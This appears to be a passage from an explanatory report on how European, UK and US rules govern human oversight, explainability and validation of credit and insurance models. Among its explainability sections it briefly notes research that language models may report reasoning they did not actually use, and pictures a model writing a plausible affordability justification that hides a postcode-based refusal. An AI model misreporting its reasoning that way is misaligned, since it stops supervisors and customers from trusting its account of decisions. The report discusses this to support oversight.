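The oversight measures must be proportionate to the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. A separate article requires the firm that uses the system, called the deployer, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A bank that builds its own credit model is both provider and deployer. Before using a credit or insurance system on the list, the deployer must also assess its effect on fundamental rights and describe how human oversight will work. An examiner can then compare this written description with what the firm does in practice.

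None of this requires a person to approve each loan. A bank could satisfy Article 14 with staff who can effectively monitor the system and intervene. A bank's or insurer's financial supervisor will normally check compliance with Article 14, whereas a data protection authority enforces Article 22. The two authorities could examine the same loan process and look for different things.

The Act's credit category excludes systems used to detect financial fraud. A bank can therefore use AI to spot stolen cards without meeting Article 14, but a lender would find it harder to claim the exemption for a single model that predicted both fraud and ordinary default. The exemption does not affect the GDPR. If software freezes a customer's account and the customer cannot pay the rent, Article 22 may well apply, although the GDPR's preamble accepts that national or EU law can authorise automated decisions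 to monitor and prevent fraud.

These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but a few days earlier the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for credit, insurance and the other uses on the same list. The regulation's preamble attributes the postponement to delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities. The text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the amendments did not change the wording of Article 14.

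The Act will cover a high-risk system in use before the new date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. (Systems meant for public authorities have a deadline in 2030.) A bank that introduces a credit model in November 2027 could therefore run it for years without any duty under Article 14. Banks retrain credit models regularly, so there may be disputes about when retraining counts as a significant design change.

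### A person on request

Consumer borrowers have a newer right under Article 18(8) of the EU's Consumer Credit Directive, adopted in 2023. It applies whenever a lender's creditworthiness assessment involves automated processing of personal data, even if that processing is not the main basis for the decision. A lender therefore cannot avoid the duty by adding an employee to the process.

The consumer can request human intervention from the lender, which includes a clear explanation of the assessment, a chance to give their own view, and a review of both the assessment and the loan decision. Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, regards this provision as the central one for explaining credit scores in the EU, because the AI Act's own right to an explanation applies only where other EU law does not already provide one.

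EU countries had to apply their national versions of the directive from 20 November 2026. The directive covers most consumer loans of up to €100,000 but not mortgages. A directive works through national law, so if a country is late in passing its version, a consumer there generally can't enforce the right directly against a private lender.

The directive requires the lender to provide a human reviewer only after a consumer asks for one, and it does not require the reviewer to be someone new. If the clerk who approved the refusal also reviews it, the consumer may get little more than a second look. That second look should still be better informed, because the consumer can now point out, for instance, that the credit file contains somebody else's debt.

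### Britain and the United States

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR when it left the EU and has since amended its own version. Eduverse's *Automated individual decision-making* notes that Articles 22A to 22D have replaced Article 22. Under these articles, which the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 introduced, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. A firm judging whether involvement is meaningful must consider, among other things, how far profiling produced the decision. Ministers can specify in regulations what does or does not count as meaningful involvement.

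This test looks harder to pass than the one in the original Article 22, because the requirement that human involvement be meaningful is now in the law itself. But a British lender has much less need to pass it. If the lender uses no sensitive data, it can generally let software decide alone without showing that this is necessary for a contract or that the customer consented. It must still tell the customer about the decision, let them respond and contest it, and provide human intervention if they ask. In the EU, a lender that cannot rely on an exception has a strong reason to claim that a person took part.

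The SCHUFA judgment does not bind UK courts, because it came after the UK left the EU, though they may take it into account. A lender with customers in both Dublin and Belfast could therefore face two different legal tests for the same model.

US federal credit law has no equivalent to these tests. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 prohibits discrimination and requires lenders to give refused applicants specific reasons. Its implementing rules expressly recognise statistical scoring systems, and a lender may let one decide without human involvement. In *The European Union general data protection regulation*, Hoofnagle, van der Sloot and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2025, first published 2019) write that US and European privacy law began to diverge in the 1970s. The United States wrote rules for particular sectors, including credit reporting, while European countries applied theirs to nearly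 all processing of personal data. The three scholars see a clear preference in the GDPR for keeping humans in the loop.

Under the American approach, lenders do not have to prove what a reviewer did, and an applicant who is given accurate reasons may be able to correct an error or improve a later application. But if the score is wrong because of something the model cannot take into account, such as an illness that has since ended, federal law gives the applicant no right to have a person consider it.

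### Presence and effectiveness

Article 22 and Article 14 can lead to opposite conclusions about the same employee. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, explain why by looking at what causes a decision. They compare a human in the loop to a gate and a human on the loop to a switch. A clerk is a gate if the software waits for their approval, and a switch if it sends out a refusal after 30 minutes unless they veto it, even if their desk and screen are the same in both cases.

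Baum and Laux argue that Article 22, as worded, is about whether a person was present in the chain of decision, whereas Article 14 is about whether that person was an effective overseer. An employee who clicks "approve" on everything is a gate, because no loan goes out without the click, and that may be enough for Article 22. But the employee is not overseeing the system in the sense of Article 14, which they say requires someone who is prepared, and in a position, to monitor it and intervene. They conclude that a well-designed switch may protect people better than a nominal gate.

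The contrast is weaker beyond the wording of Article 22. In their 2018 guidelines, the data protection authorities said that human involvement must be more than a token gesture and must come from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. In their view, a firm whose staff routinely apply automated profiles without really influencing the result is still making solely automated decisions. The CJEU took a similar approach in the SCHUFA judgment, considering how much the score influenced the outcome. The Irish Data Protection Commission's public guidance, *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling*, is less careful. It describes processing as automated when it happens "without human intervention", which a lender could easily take to mean that any intervention is enough.

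The Act does not say how effective oversight must be under Article 14. Baum and Laux acknowledge that this threshold is hard to set without an agreed measure of "safe enough". A bank could also have the opposite problem from the one they describe. If it had excellent monitoring but no one approving individual loans, it might satisfy Article 14 and still break Article 22, unless it qualified for an exception.

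Giving both jobs to one employee also has risks. Baum and Laux warn that someone who must act for the process to work may become too involved to judge it objectively. They suggest adding a separate overseer who looks at patterns across many decisions. For the lender with one clerk, this might be a manager who checks each month which recommendations the clerk changed.

### One clerk under every test

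Suppose the software recommends refusing 3,000 of the lender's 10,000 applications a month, and the clerk changes 100 recommendations, all from refusal to approval. The clerk accepts 99% of all recommendations, but this figure makes them look slightly more passive than they are, because they overturn about 3.3% of the recommended refusals. However, if the clerk works 150 hours a month, they have an average of only 54 seconds for each application.

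| Test | What it depends on | Likely result for the lender |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22, on its wording alone | Whether a person took part | Outside the prohibition, since the clerk approves every case |
| Article 22, as the authorities read it | Whether the clerk has real influence | Doubtful; the lender needs evidence about the 100 changes, or an exception |
| Article 22 after SCHUFA, with a score bought from an agency | Whether the score plays a determining role | The agency's score is probably a decision, since 96.7% of recommended refusals stand |
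| AI Act Article 14 | Whether people can oversee the system effectively | No duty before 2 December 2027; after that, the clerk's approvals alone are unlikely to be enough |
| Consumer Credit Directive | Whether the assessment involves automated processing | Applicants can request human intervention, whatever the clerk does |
| UK law | Whether human involvement is meaningful | If it is not, the lender can generally continue but must provide the safeguards |
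| US federal credit law | Whether the lender gives proper reasons and avoids discrimination | The lender does not need the clerk |

Even a careful reviewer would leave most of the software's recommendations alone if they were very good, so the 99% figure does not prove that the clerk approves them without thought. An authority would learn more from the 100 changes. If the clerk had found, say, a new job or a repaid debt that the software had missed, the lender could argue that the review was real. That argument would be harder to defend if the changes followed no pattern, or if the clerk made them only when a branch manager telephoned.

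The lender might do better to stop requiring the clerk's approval. If it qualified for the contract exception, it could openly let the software decide, and the clerk could spend the same 150 hours on 300 half-hour reviews, with time to read each file and speak to the applicant. The lender would still need somebody to monitor the system as a whole, and the clerk would see only the applicants who asked for a review. The other refused applicants, at least 2,700 each month, would lose the 54 seconds of the clerk's time that they get now.

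## Why are automated outcomes hard for a supervisor to understand?

An examiner who visits the lender with one clerk can ask about the 100 recommendations the clerk changed last month. Finding out why the software recommended 3,000 refusals is much harder. A global explanation would cover the main drivers of the score across all applicants, such as income and missed payments, while a local explanation would cover the drivers of one applicant's score.

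Explanations of a model's overall behaviour and local explanations of individual decisions cannot replace each other. Income may matter most across 10,000 applications but have nothing to do with the refusal of a well-paid surgeon who went bankrupt last year. An examiner could also read 20 local explanations, find each of them sensible, and still miss that the model refuses older applicants more often than younger ones with similar finances.

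To understand an AI agent's result, the examiner also needs to know the steps that led to it. In its June 2026 draft, the FSB applies the distinction between global and local explanations to agents. A global explanation describes the agent's usual patterns of action, and a local one traces the reasoning, tools and intermediate decisions behind a single result. An agent that pays the wrong supplier may have misread the invoice, looked up an old account number or skipped a check. The payment looks the same in each case, but the bank would have to fix a different fault.

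The FSB values explanations as a means of holding someone accountable, judging whether a model rests on sound reasoning, and checking that it complies with the law. Finance Watch, a European group that campaigns on financial regulation, told the FSB that without adequate explanations, customers, investors and regulators may struggle to detect errors and biases.

### Why the code is not enough

A supervisor may be able to obtain a model's code and its weights, which are the numbers the model learned from past cases. For a simple model, these would be enough to understand its outcomes. Suppose a risk score starts at 20, adds 5 for each missed payment and subtracts 1 for every £2,000 of income. An applicant with two missed payments and an income of £30,000 scores 20 + 10 − 15 = 15. The supervisor can see from the formula how the model treats applicants in general, and can work out by hand how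 it scored this one.

Many credit models use boosted trees. The model scores an applicant by adding up small contributions from hundreds of trees, each of which applies a few yes-or-no tests to the applicant's data. If a model had 500 trees with three tests each, an examiner could record all 1,500 results for one applicant and still have little idea why the lender refused the loan. Income might appear in 200 of the trees, at different thresholds, and its effect in each tree would depend on the results of the other two tests.

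Language models are even harder to understand. In one of the FSB's examples, an insurer uses a vendor's model to help process claims, and the vendor admits that it doesn't fully understand how the model produces a particular output from its input. The FSB therefore distinguishes explainability from transparency, which means that the right people receive information about a system. A vendor could give the supervisor all the information it has without making the model's outputs any easier to understand.

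Testing the system on every possible applicant is also impractical. Twenty yes-or-no inputs produce more than a million combinations, and each additional yes-or-no input doubles that number.

Access to the model is still useful because an examiner can run it. They can raise a refused applicant's income by £5,000, leave everything else unchanged and see whether the model approves the application. Most post-hoc explanation tools, which use a separate method to explain an output after the model has produced it, automate some version of this experiment.

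### How to divide a score among its causes

Suppose a lender refuses anyone with a risk score above 30, and the score depends on two features, or inputs: low income and missed payments. With neither feature, the score is 0. Either one alone raises it to 10. Together they raise it to 40, because the model has learned that people on low incomes who have missed payments are especially likely to default. The lender refuses an applicant with both. How much of the 40 comes from each feature?

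One way to measure each feature's contribution to the score is to add the features in turn. If income goes first, it adds 10 and the missed payments add the remaining 30. If the missed payments go first, they add 10 and income adds 30. Each feature adds 20 on average, and these averages add up to the score. This average is called the Shapley value, after the mathematician Lloyd Shapley, who devised it in the 1950s to divide a group's gains among its members. SHAP, one of the most widely used explanation tools, applies the same idea to models.

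An equally reasonable method starts from the full score and removes one feature at a time. Without low income, the score falls from 40 to 10, so income accounts for 30 points. Missed payments also account for 30. The two parts add up to 60, which is more than the score, because this method counts the 20 points that come from the combination twice.

So far the methods differ on the amounts but not on which feature matters more. Now suppose the applicant also has a recently opened bank account, for which the model adds 25 points regardless of the other features. The score is then 65.

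| Method | Low income | Missed payments | New account | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add each feature by itself to a score of 0 | 10 | 10 | 25 | 45 |
| Shapley value | 20 | 20 | 25 | 65 |
| Remove each feature by itself from the full score | 30 | 30 | 25 | 85 |

The new account was the main reason for the score according to the Shapley values, but the least important of the three features according to the removal method. Neither result is a mistake, because removal measures how far the score would fall without a feature, while Shapley values divide the whole score among the features. An examiner who reads that "the main factor was a new account" therefore has to ask which method the lender used.

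Other tools avoid dividing the score. Górski describes counterfactual explanations, which state what would have to be different for the decision to change. In the version with two features, either a higher income or a clean payment record would bring the score down to 10, so there are two correct counterfactuals and the lender could give the applicant either one. In Górski's own example, a refused applicant of 55 learns that the lender would have approved them at 50. The applicant can't act on this, whereas a tool designed for "actionable recourse" would suggest something like cancelling some credit cards. A supervisor would probably prefer the answer about age, because it reveals that the model counts age against people.

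### What can go wrong with an explanation

To calculate a Shapley value for income, a tool needs the model's score without income, but most models require a value for every input. SHAP commonly substitutes values from other applicants. If inputs are correlated, this can create unrealistic combinations, such as an income of £15,000 with monthly mortgage payments of £3,000. The explanation then relies partly on scores that may mean little, because the model's training data contained no such cases.

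Correlation can also hide a strong driver by splitting its weight across several features. Suppose income is worth 30 points in total, but the model receives it in three overlapping forms: declared salary, average monthly deposits and tax paid. If each gets 10 points, all three will rank below a single unrelated feature worth 15. Correlation can also let a permitted feature stand in for a forbidden one. In another of the FSB's examples, a retail lender asks its consumer compliance experts to examine a machine-learning model before launch. They find features that are harmless in themselves but correlated with characteristics the lender may not use, and the lender drops those features. A list of the model's main drivers would have included them but not shown the correlation.

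The choice of comparison group also matters. Suppose each £1,000 of income above the comparison group's average takes 2 points off an applicant's risk score. If the average is £30,000, an income of £33,000 counts 6 points in the applicant's favour. A year later, the lender updates the comparison group and the average becomes £35,000. The same income now counts 4 points against the applicant, although neither the model nor the applicant has changed.

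John (2025), in *Fair and Explainable Credit-Scoring under Concept Drift*, studied how explanations changed over time in loan data from 2015 to 2024. Each year's model learned from all the previous years. As borrowers changed, standard SHAP explanations became unstable, and John points out that a borrower could get a different explanation for the same outcome six months later. Regularly updating the group of borrowers used for comparison made the explanations more stable without making the predictions less accurate. These results come from one dataset, and more stable explanations are not always more accurate. If a recession makes a model rely more on employment, for example, its explanations should change. To compare two years, an examiner would want the lender to have kept the model and comparison group from each.

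Some tools, such as LIME, explain a model by building a simpler one. LIME makes many slightly altered copies of an application, records the model's output for each, and fits a simple model to the results. The weights it reports are those of the simple model, not the original. Because the alterations are random, two runs can give different explanations for the same refusal. Pathak (2026), in *TRACE*, considers this problem built into the method. Using more copies should reduce the variation. A firm can get the same explanation every time by fixing the random starting point, but a different starting point could still give a different explanation.

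A simpler model used to explain a lender's model can also get the outcome wrong. If the two agree on 95% of 10,000 applications, they disagree on 500. For those applicants, the reasons drawn from the simpler model explain a decision the lender did not make.

An explanation that a firm supplies may also conceal a factor that influenced the decision.

Anyone can ask a language model to set out its reasoning, but research shows that a model may describe one set of steps while actually using another. The insurer in the FSB's example asks its model for this reasoning but, because it knows of that research, has qualified staff check the output before using it. The same caution applies to an agent's records. If the log shows that the payment agent looked up a supplier's account at 10:02 and sent the money at 10:03, an examiner can compare both entries with the bank's other systems, but has no such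 check on the agent's stated reason.

A description of an agent's usual behavior can also go out of date quickly. The FSB warns in its final report, quoted in PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026), that agents' actions and capabilities can change over time, especially when they gain new tools or receive new prompts. For example, a description that was accurate in March might be wrong in April if the bank has since connected the agent to another database.

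### Do the tools work on real models?

In an early set of tests published in 2022, the American research non-profit FinRegLab and researchers at Stanford tried commercial and open-source explanation tools on consumer lending models. Some tools reliably identified features that mattered to a model's predictions, but no single tool was best for every purpose.

Pathak describes an audit of a fraud detection system that handled 50,000 transactions a day with 98.46% accuracy. The firm had the explanation tools SHAP and LIME available. When the auditors asked why the system had denied a particular transaction, the firm could produce an explanation but could not show that it was good enough. By Pathak's measure, 23% of the system's decisions lacked an adequate explanation on the day of the audit. Among transactions above $10,000, the figure was 62%.

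These figures depend heavily on Pathak's own measure, which combines how much of an output the top features account for, how far SHAP and LIME agree, and how stable the explanations are over time. In the example with the new account, two sound methods ranked the same three features in opposite ways, so the 23% may partly reflect differences between the tools rather than a fault in the system. Pathak also describes only one, unnamed system. The gap between 23% and 62% is more informative than either number because both come from the same measure. A supervisor who relied on an average for the whole system would have missed that the explanations were worst where the most money was at stake.

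The FSB advises firms to combine explanation methods, which it calls triangulation, and not to rely on explanations as their only safeguard. An examiner has some reason for confidence if the methods agree, but if they disagree, the explanation depends on the question each method answers, and the examiner has to decide which question matters.

### Simple models or better questions

A regulator could avoid these problems by allowing only models that people can fully understand. In *Unpacking the Black Box*, Blattner, Nelson and Spiess (2021) work out when this would be a good idea. They treat regulation as a game between a regulator and a lender who want somewhat different things. The regulator restricts which models the lender may use, the lender builds the best model it can within that restriction, and the regulator sees only a simple description of the result.

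The regulator can either allow only simple models, which it will understand completely, or allow any model, provided that a simple description of it passes a test.

To solve the game, Blattner and colleagues assume that the lender wants the most accurate predictions possible and may use complex models. The description is a linear regression of the model's scores on a few chosen features, which means that it finds the weights on those features that best reproduce the scores. They also assume that the regulator knows as much as the lender about how borrowers behave. Under these assumptions, the lender's model f splits into two parts:

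f(x) = β · s + r(x)

Here x stands for all the information the model has about an applicant, s for the few features in the description, and β for their weights, which the regulator can dictate. The remainder, r(x), is everything the description leaves out, and the lender chooses it freely.

In one of their examples, a lending model uses two features: whether the applicant has defaulted before and whether they have a credit line secured on their home. A home credit line suggests a reliable borrower in good times but a risky one in bad times. Suppose, for illustration, that it raises the chance of repayment by 4 percentage points in good years and lowers it by 10 in bad years, and that one year in ten is bad. The average effect is 0.9 × 4 − 0.1 × 10 = +2.6 points, so a lender that cares about the average will favour applicants with credit lines. A regulator worried about bank failures cares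 about the bad year and wants the model to treat the credit line as a risk. The regulator can see this problem and forbid it if the description of the model covers the credit line, but not if it covers only past defaults.

The main theoretical result is that a ban on complex models can be the best policy only if the regulator's ideal model is easier to describe in simple terms than the difference between what the regulator and the lender want. This would usually require the two to have very different aims, or simple models to predict almost as well as complex ones. Otherwise the regulator does better by allowing complex models and examining where its aims conflict with the lender's. The description of a model should also focus on that conflict. Many explanation tools are designed to summarise a model's average behaviour as fully as possible. Blattner and colleagues show that this is generally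 inefficient, because the features that explain most of the scores need not be the ones the regulator and the lender disagree about.

They then tested the policies on credit bureau data. Their hypothetical lender built a boosted-tree model from more than 500 features of over 200,000 borrowers. They compared the policies on borrowers whose data was not used to build the model. An unrestricted lender was 4.5 percentage points more likely to approve non-minority applicants than minority applicants. A very simple model reduced this gap by only 1 point and predicted default considerably worse. A complex model that had to pass a test based on a general-purpose description cut the gap to 0.9 points. When the description focused on differences between groups, the gap almost disappeared and the model still predicted well. In a second exercise, with a regulator concerned about recessions, complex models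 also did better than simple ones in both good and bad economic conditions.

An explanation can leave out most of a model and still be useful to a supervisor. Even a general-purpose description produced most of the improvement, but only because the supervisor rejected models that failed the test. Reading the descriptions alone would have achieved nothing. A targeted description helps only with problems the supervisor has already thought of, and for group differences it requires data on who belongs to which group. The theory also assumes that the lender cares only about accuracy. A lender that stood to gain from evading the test might put whatever the regulator disliked into the part of the model that the description left out.

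### How much explanation regulators ask for

International guidance has moved in a similar direction. *Managing explanations*, a 2025 paper for the Financial Stability Institute by Prenio, Yong and two colleagues, suggests that regulators may need to accept some loss of explainability in return for better performance, as long as firms assess and manage the risks. The FSB cites the paper when it warns about the limits of explanation methods.

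Under the FSB's draft, a firm may choose the more explainable model when a complex one does not perform significantly better. One large bank put a machine-learning model for its trading business on hold because it was harder to assess than the existing model and did not consistently outperform it. Where a complex model does perform better, the draft allows more opacity in fraud detection than in credit and insurance, because credit and insurance decisions can have a high impact on customers. But a fraud model also affects customers when it blocks their payments, as Pathak's auditors illustrate.

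The draft does not rule out opaque credit models either. The retail lender that dropped the suspect features did not understand how its model turned inputs into outputs, how it weighted the features or which ones it used in a given run. The FSB still presents the lender's approach as reasonable because the lender added compensating controls, including higher performance standards and a comparison with its older model. If such controls cannot reduce the risk to a level the firm accepts, the draft says the firm should consider a more explainable system, even one that performs worse. The final guidance of October 2026 keeps the basic choice between more explainable systems and compensating controls, according to InfoCom's *Ανθρώπινη έγκριση βάσει κινδύνου προτείνει το FSB για τους AI agents* (2026).

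Finance Watch is less willing to accept this trade-off. It argues that people can't practically intervene if they can't analyse an output, which would undermine human oversight as a safeguard for opaque systems. This is too strong as a general claim, because an employee who doesn't know why a payment program is sending money to the wrong accounts can still stop it. The argument is stronger for a single loan decision, because a reviewer who can't tell why the model refused an applicant has little basis for deciding whether to overrule it.

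In Britain, the FCA expects firms to apply proportionate controls so that they can explain decisions, according to the National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services* (2026). In October 2026, the FCA found that some firms lacked even a formal process for testing, challenging and approving uses of AI, which left gaps in their documentation. Others assumed, without checking, that customers would understand their AI's output. Explanation tools such as SHAP cannot help an examiner much if the firm has not recorded which version of a model made the decision.

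Supervisors may eventually be able to produce explanations themselves. According to the FSB, Project Noor's prototype tools would turn a model's logic into plain language and charts and show how sensitive a decision is to change. The project uses the latest explanation techniques, but these do not in themselves solve the problems with correlated inputs or comparison groups. The advantage would be that a supervisor could aim its own tool at the conflict that concerns it, as Blattner and colleagues recommend, whereas a lender naturally chooses the description that makes its model look good. The supervisor would still need to be able to run the model, which may be difficult if it belongs to a vendor.

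### Explain the decision or justify it?

Górski thinks much of this effort is misdirected, at least where it concerns customers. The argument uses a distinction from the philosophy of science between the context of discovery (how someone arrived at an idea) and the context of justification (what supports it). A chemist may think of a molecule's structure in a dream, but other chemists will judge it by the experiments. Lawyers have made a similar point about judges, who may start from a hunch but have to ground the ruling in law.

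Technical explanations of a credit score belong to the context of discovery, meaning that they describe how the model reached the score. If a customer learns that their age contributed 40% towards a refusal, they know something about the model, but not whether the lender was entitled to use their age in this way or what it has to do with their ability to repay. Górski argues that giving customers such figures can create a "regulatory fiction", in which the lender complies with the duty to explain but the customer is no better off.

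A justification would connect the refusal to the rules. The EU's Consumer Credit Directive requires lenders to assess applicants using relevant and accurate information about their income, expenses and other financial circumstances, and the information must be necessary and proportionate to the loan. A lender might therefore write that the repayments would be £400 a month and that the applicant has £350 left after rent and existing debts. The applicant can check those figures, dispute them or ask for a smaller loan. Despite the paper's title, Górski would keep technical explanations and proposes reading the right to an explanation broadly, so that it covers both the technical account and the legal justification.

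A supervisor still needs the technical account, because a justification can be legally sound and have nothing to do with how the decision was made. A model might refuse an applicant because of their postcode, and a language model might then read the file and write a plausible explanation based on affordability. The applicant could not tell, but an examiner could by comparing enough cases. If the lender says it refused the applicant because the repayments exceeded their spare income, the examiner can pull the files of 200 other applicants in the same position. If the lender approved 120 of them, something else must have helped to decide the case.

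## How can a supervisor check a system it cannot explain?

A supervisor may never learn why a model with 500 decision trees refused a particular applicant, but it can find out which data the lender used to build the model, how many approved borrowers repaid, and whether anyone at the lender tried to prove the model wrong. Validation, which the lender carries out and the supervisor reviews, covers all three.

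*Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which the Federal Reserve and the other two US federal banking agencies issued jointly in April 2026, divides validation into conceptual soundness, outcomes analysis and ongoing monitoring. It also calls for "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by independent experts throughout a model's life. Opacity makes conceptual soundness much harder to judge but hinders outcomes analysis less.

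### Validation without an explanation

To assess conceptual soundness, a validator asks whether the model's design makes sense. If a risk score adds 5 points for each missed payment, the validator can ask why it adds 5 and not 10. Nobody can usefully ask that about every branch in a model made of 500 decision trees. The US guidance says that studying a model's theory may be impractical in some cases, and suggests using measures of interpretability or comparisons with other models instead. The validator can still examine the choices that people made. If the lender built its model only on loans from years when few borrowers lost their jobs, a validator can foresee that it may perform poorly in a recession without tracing how it produces individual scores.

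Outcomes analysis compares a model's predictions with what happened, so it can be done without knowing how the model works. Suppose the model approved 600 applicants and gave them an average default probability of 4%. The lender should then expect 24 defaults. If 30 borrowers default, the model may still be sound, because chance alone would produce 30 or more defaults about one time in eight, but it would almost never produce 45 or more. The main drawback is delay, since borrowers may take a year or more to default, and by then the lender may have replaced the model.

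Monitoring can quickly show that something has changed, but the cause is harder to find when the model is opaque. If the approval rate drops from 60% to 50% in a week, an advertising campaign may have attracted riskier applicants, or a data feed may have failed. With a complex model, an analyst has to rely on explanation tools to find out which happened, and those tools may give conflicting answers.

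Under the US guidance, effective challenge depends on the challengers' expertise, their independence and their standing in the organisation. An opaque model gives them fewer specific assumptions to dispute, so the developers can answer most objections by pointing to the model's accuracy. Challengers with enough standing can still insist on a simpler model or block the launch. A supervisor might therefore ask how often a bank's validators have delayed or rejected a model, and also read their reports on the models they passed.

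The guidance advises a bank to understand the design of any model it buys from a vendor and the data behind it. If the vendor won't disclose these, the bank has to rely more on how the model performs with its own customers.

### The people a model refuses

In lending, outcomes analysis covers only the applicants who were approved, even if the supervisor has full access to the model. Suppose a model assesses 1,000 applicants and approves 600, of whom 30 default. The lender knows that 5% of its borrowers failed to repay, but it does not know whether the 400 applicants it refused would have repaid, because they never received a loan.

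The table shows what the lender might be missing. It uses the earlier car-loan figures of a £600 profit on each repaid loan and a £5,400 loss on each default.

| Share of the 400 who would have defaulted | Number who would have repaid | Result of lending to all 400 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 380 | £120,000 profit |
| 10% | 360 | No profit or loss |
| 20% | 320 | £240,000 loss |

The lender's records would be the same in every row: 600 loans and 30 defaults. If 5% of the refused applicants would have defaulted, they were as reliable as those the model accepted, and the lender lost money by refusing them. If 20% would have defaulted, refusing them as a group made commercial sense, although 320 of them would have repaid. A supervisor counting "wrong" refusals must therefore decide whether to include everyone who would have repaid or only those whose risk was below the lender's cut-off. The supervisor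 can't get either number from the records.

Because these lost customers never show up as losses, the gap also tends to make lenders more cautious. If the lender retrains the model on its own loans, the new version will learn only from people the old one approved.

Overrides provide some of the missing information. Suppose loan officers approve 40 of the 400 applicants the model refused, and only 2 of the 40 default. The officers did not pick these 40 at random, so their 5% default rate can't be applied to the other 360, even though it matches the rate among applicants the model approved. The officers may have chosen people with a new job or a recently repaid debt. The other 360 could have a default rate of 30%, or 108 defaults, which would bring the overall rate to 27.5%. The overrides do prove that the model refused at least 38 people who went on to repay, and the officers' notes may show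 what it missed.

Random selection would solve this problem, but it would cost money. If the lender approved 40 of the 400 by lottery and 12 defaulted, it could estimate a default rate of 30% for the whole group, with a 95% range of roughly 18% to 45%. If these were car loans, the lender would lose about £48,000 on the experiment. A lender would probably use smaller loans, and rules on responsible lending may prevent it from including applicants who clearly can't afford the repayments. Credit bureau data on refused applicants who borrowed elsewhere would cost less, but those borrowers aren't a random sample either, because another lender selected them, perhaps on different terms.

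### Three thousand clean cases

A checker can recognise some errors without waiting to see whether the borrower repays, such as a misread payslip or the wrong lending limit. For errors like these, the bank or its supervisor can draw a random sample of decisions and count the mistakes.

Finding no errors in a sample does not rule out errors in the remaining decisions. If the true error rate is p, the chance of finding no errors in n independent, randomly sampled decisions is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance equals 5% when p is approximately 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. That value is the 95% upper bound on the error rate, since any higher rate would produce an error-free sample less than 5% of the time. An error-free sample of 300 decisions therefore gives a bound of about 1%, and a bound of 0.1% requires 3,000. A single error among the 3,000 would raise the bound to about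 0.16%.

At half an hour per file, checking 3,000 decisions takes 1,500 hours, or ten months for one person who works 150 hours a month. If the lender changes its model every three months, that person can check only 900 files before each change, enough for a bound of 0.33%. The count then starts again, because the bound applies only to the version that made those decisions.

The checker can save the files from the earlier test with their correct answers and run them through the new version in minutes. This should show whether the update has caused errors in cases the system used to handle correctly. But the saved files are no longer a fresh sample of the lender's applicants, and developers who have access to them can adjust the new version until it passes.

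The bound also applies only to the average error rate across all applicants. If 5% of applicants are self-employed, a random sample of 3,000 will contain about 150 of them. With no errors in those 150 cases, the upper bound for self-employed applicants is still 2%, twenty times the bound for all applicants. And the calculation assumes that errors occur independently, but many occur in batches. If the bank loads a corrupted file the day after a clean test, the file can cause thousands of wrong decisions.

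Generative systems are also harder to check because their outputs can vary for the same input. Suppose a language model reads a bank statement correctly 98 times in 100 and produces a false figure the other two times. A single test of that statement will probably find nothing wrong. Repeating the test would reveal the variation, but 30 runs on each of 100 files cannot replace 3,000 separate cases, because they still cover only 100 customers.

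A vendor's update also restarts the count, and the bank may not know what has changed, or even that there was an update. Banks can negotiate the right to keep a tested version until they have checked the new one, though few vendors will support an old version indefinitely.

### American guidance since April 2026

US regulators wrote their first joint guidance on model risk for technology that was more stable than today's. The OCC and the Federal Reserve issued it in April 2011, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) adopted it in 2017. An opinion piece in American Banker, *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, links the guidance to the 2008 financial crisis. Before the crisis, institutions had relied on complex models that underestimated how closely losses would move together under extreme stress.

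The three agencies replaced the 2011 guidance on 17 April 2026. The OCC announced the change in its bulletin *Model Risk Management* (2026), where it also withdrew its handbook on model risk, a 2021 interagency statement on models for detecting money laundering, and a 1997 bulletin that told examiners how to assess credit scoring models. The agencies expect the new guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

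The guidance's new definition of a model covers complex quantitative methods that apply statistical, economic or financial theory. It excludes simple arithmetic and software that follows fixed rules without applying such theory. A program that pays every matching invoice below $10,000 is therefore not a model, regardless of how much money it can pay out.

The agencies excluded generative AI and AI agents from the guidance because both are novel and changing rapidly, but banks must still work out suitable controls for them. In effect, the guidance describes validation in most detail for the systems that are easiest to validate. The *American Banker* piece accepts that the 2011 framework fitted language models badly, but argues that removing it without a replacement is dangerous, particularly when one agent's output becomes the next agent's input and an error can spread. The OCC's November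 2026 examination framework partly fills the gap for the banks the OCC supervises.

The April guidance is not enforceable. The Federal Reserve and the other agencies state that they will not criticise a bank for failing to follow it, so an examiner has no grounds for a formal finding solely because a validation is missing. The 2011 text was also issued as guidance, but according to American Banker, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded that it was a rule under the Congressional Review Act.

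When the agencies issued the new guidance, they promised to publish "in the near future" a request for information about banks' use of AI, including generative systems and agents. Such a request gathers comments and imposes no duties. The Daily Record (2026) still described it as a plan in June, and the agencies do not appear to have issued it by early December. The FDIC has published a separate request about its examinations of banks' information technology, as FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow* explains.

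Meanwhile, the three agencies' examiners have been asking banks directly what limits they place on AI agents, whether they can trace an agent's decisions, and how they would shut one down, according to a Reuters report in Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026). A bank can answer these questions without explaining the model, but how to validate the model is less settled. An OCC report, quoted in Goodwin's *OCC report signals AI governance guidance is on the horizon* (2026), listed "validation challenges where industry approaches are evolving" among the challenges of advanced AI.

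The rules on vendors may become more flexible too. The agencies have proposed replacing their 2023 guidance on third parties, which they believe banks applied too broadly. Under the proposal, described in The Paypers' *US agencies propose third-party risk guidance*, a bank could accept some remaining risk where it has few alternatives. A bank that depends on one of a handful of language model vendors might well argue that it has few. The comment period closed on 16 November 2026.

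### Capital models in Europe

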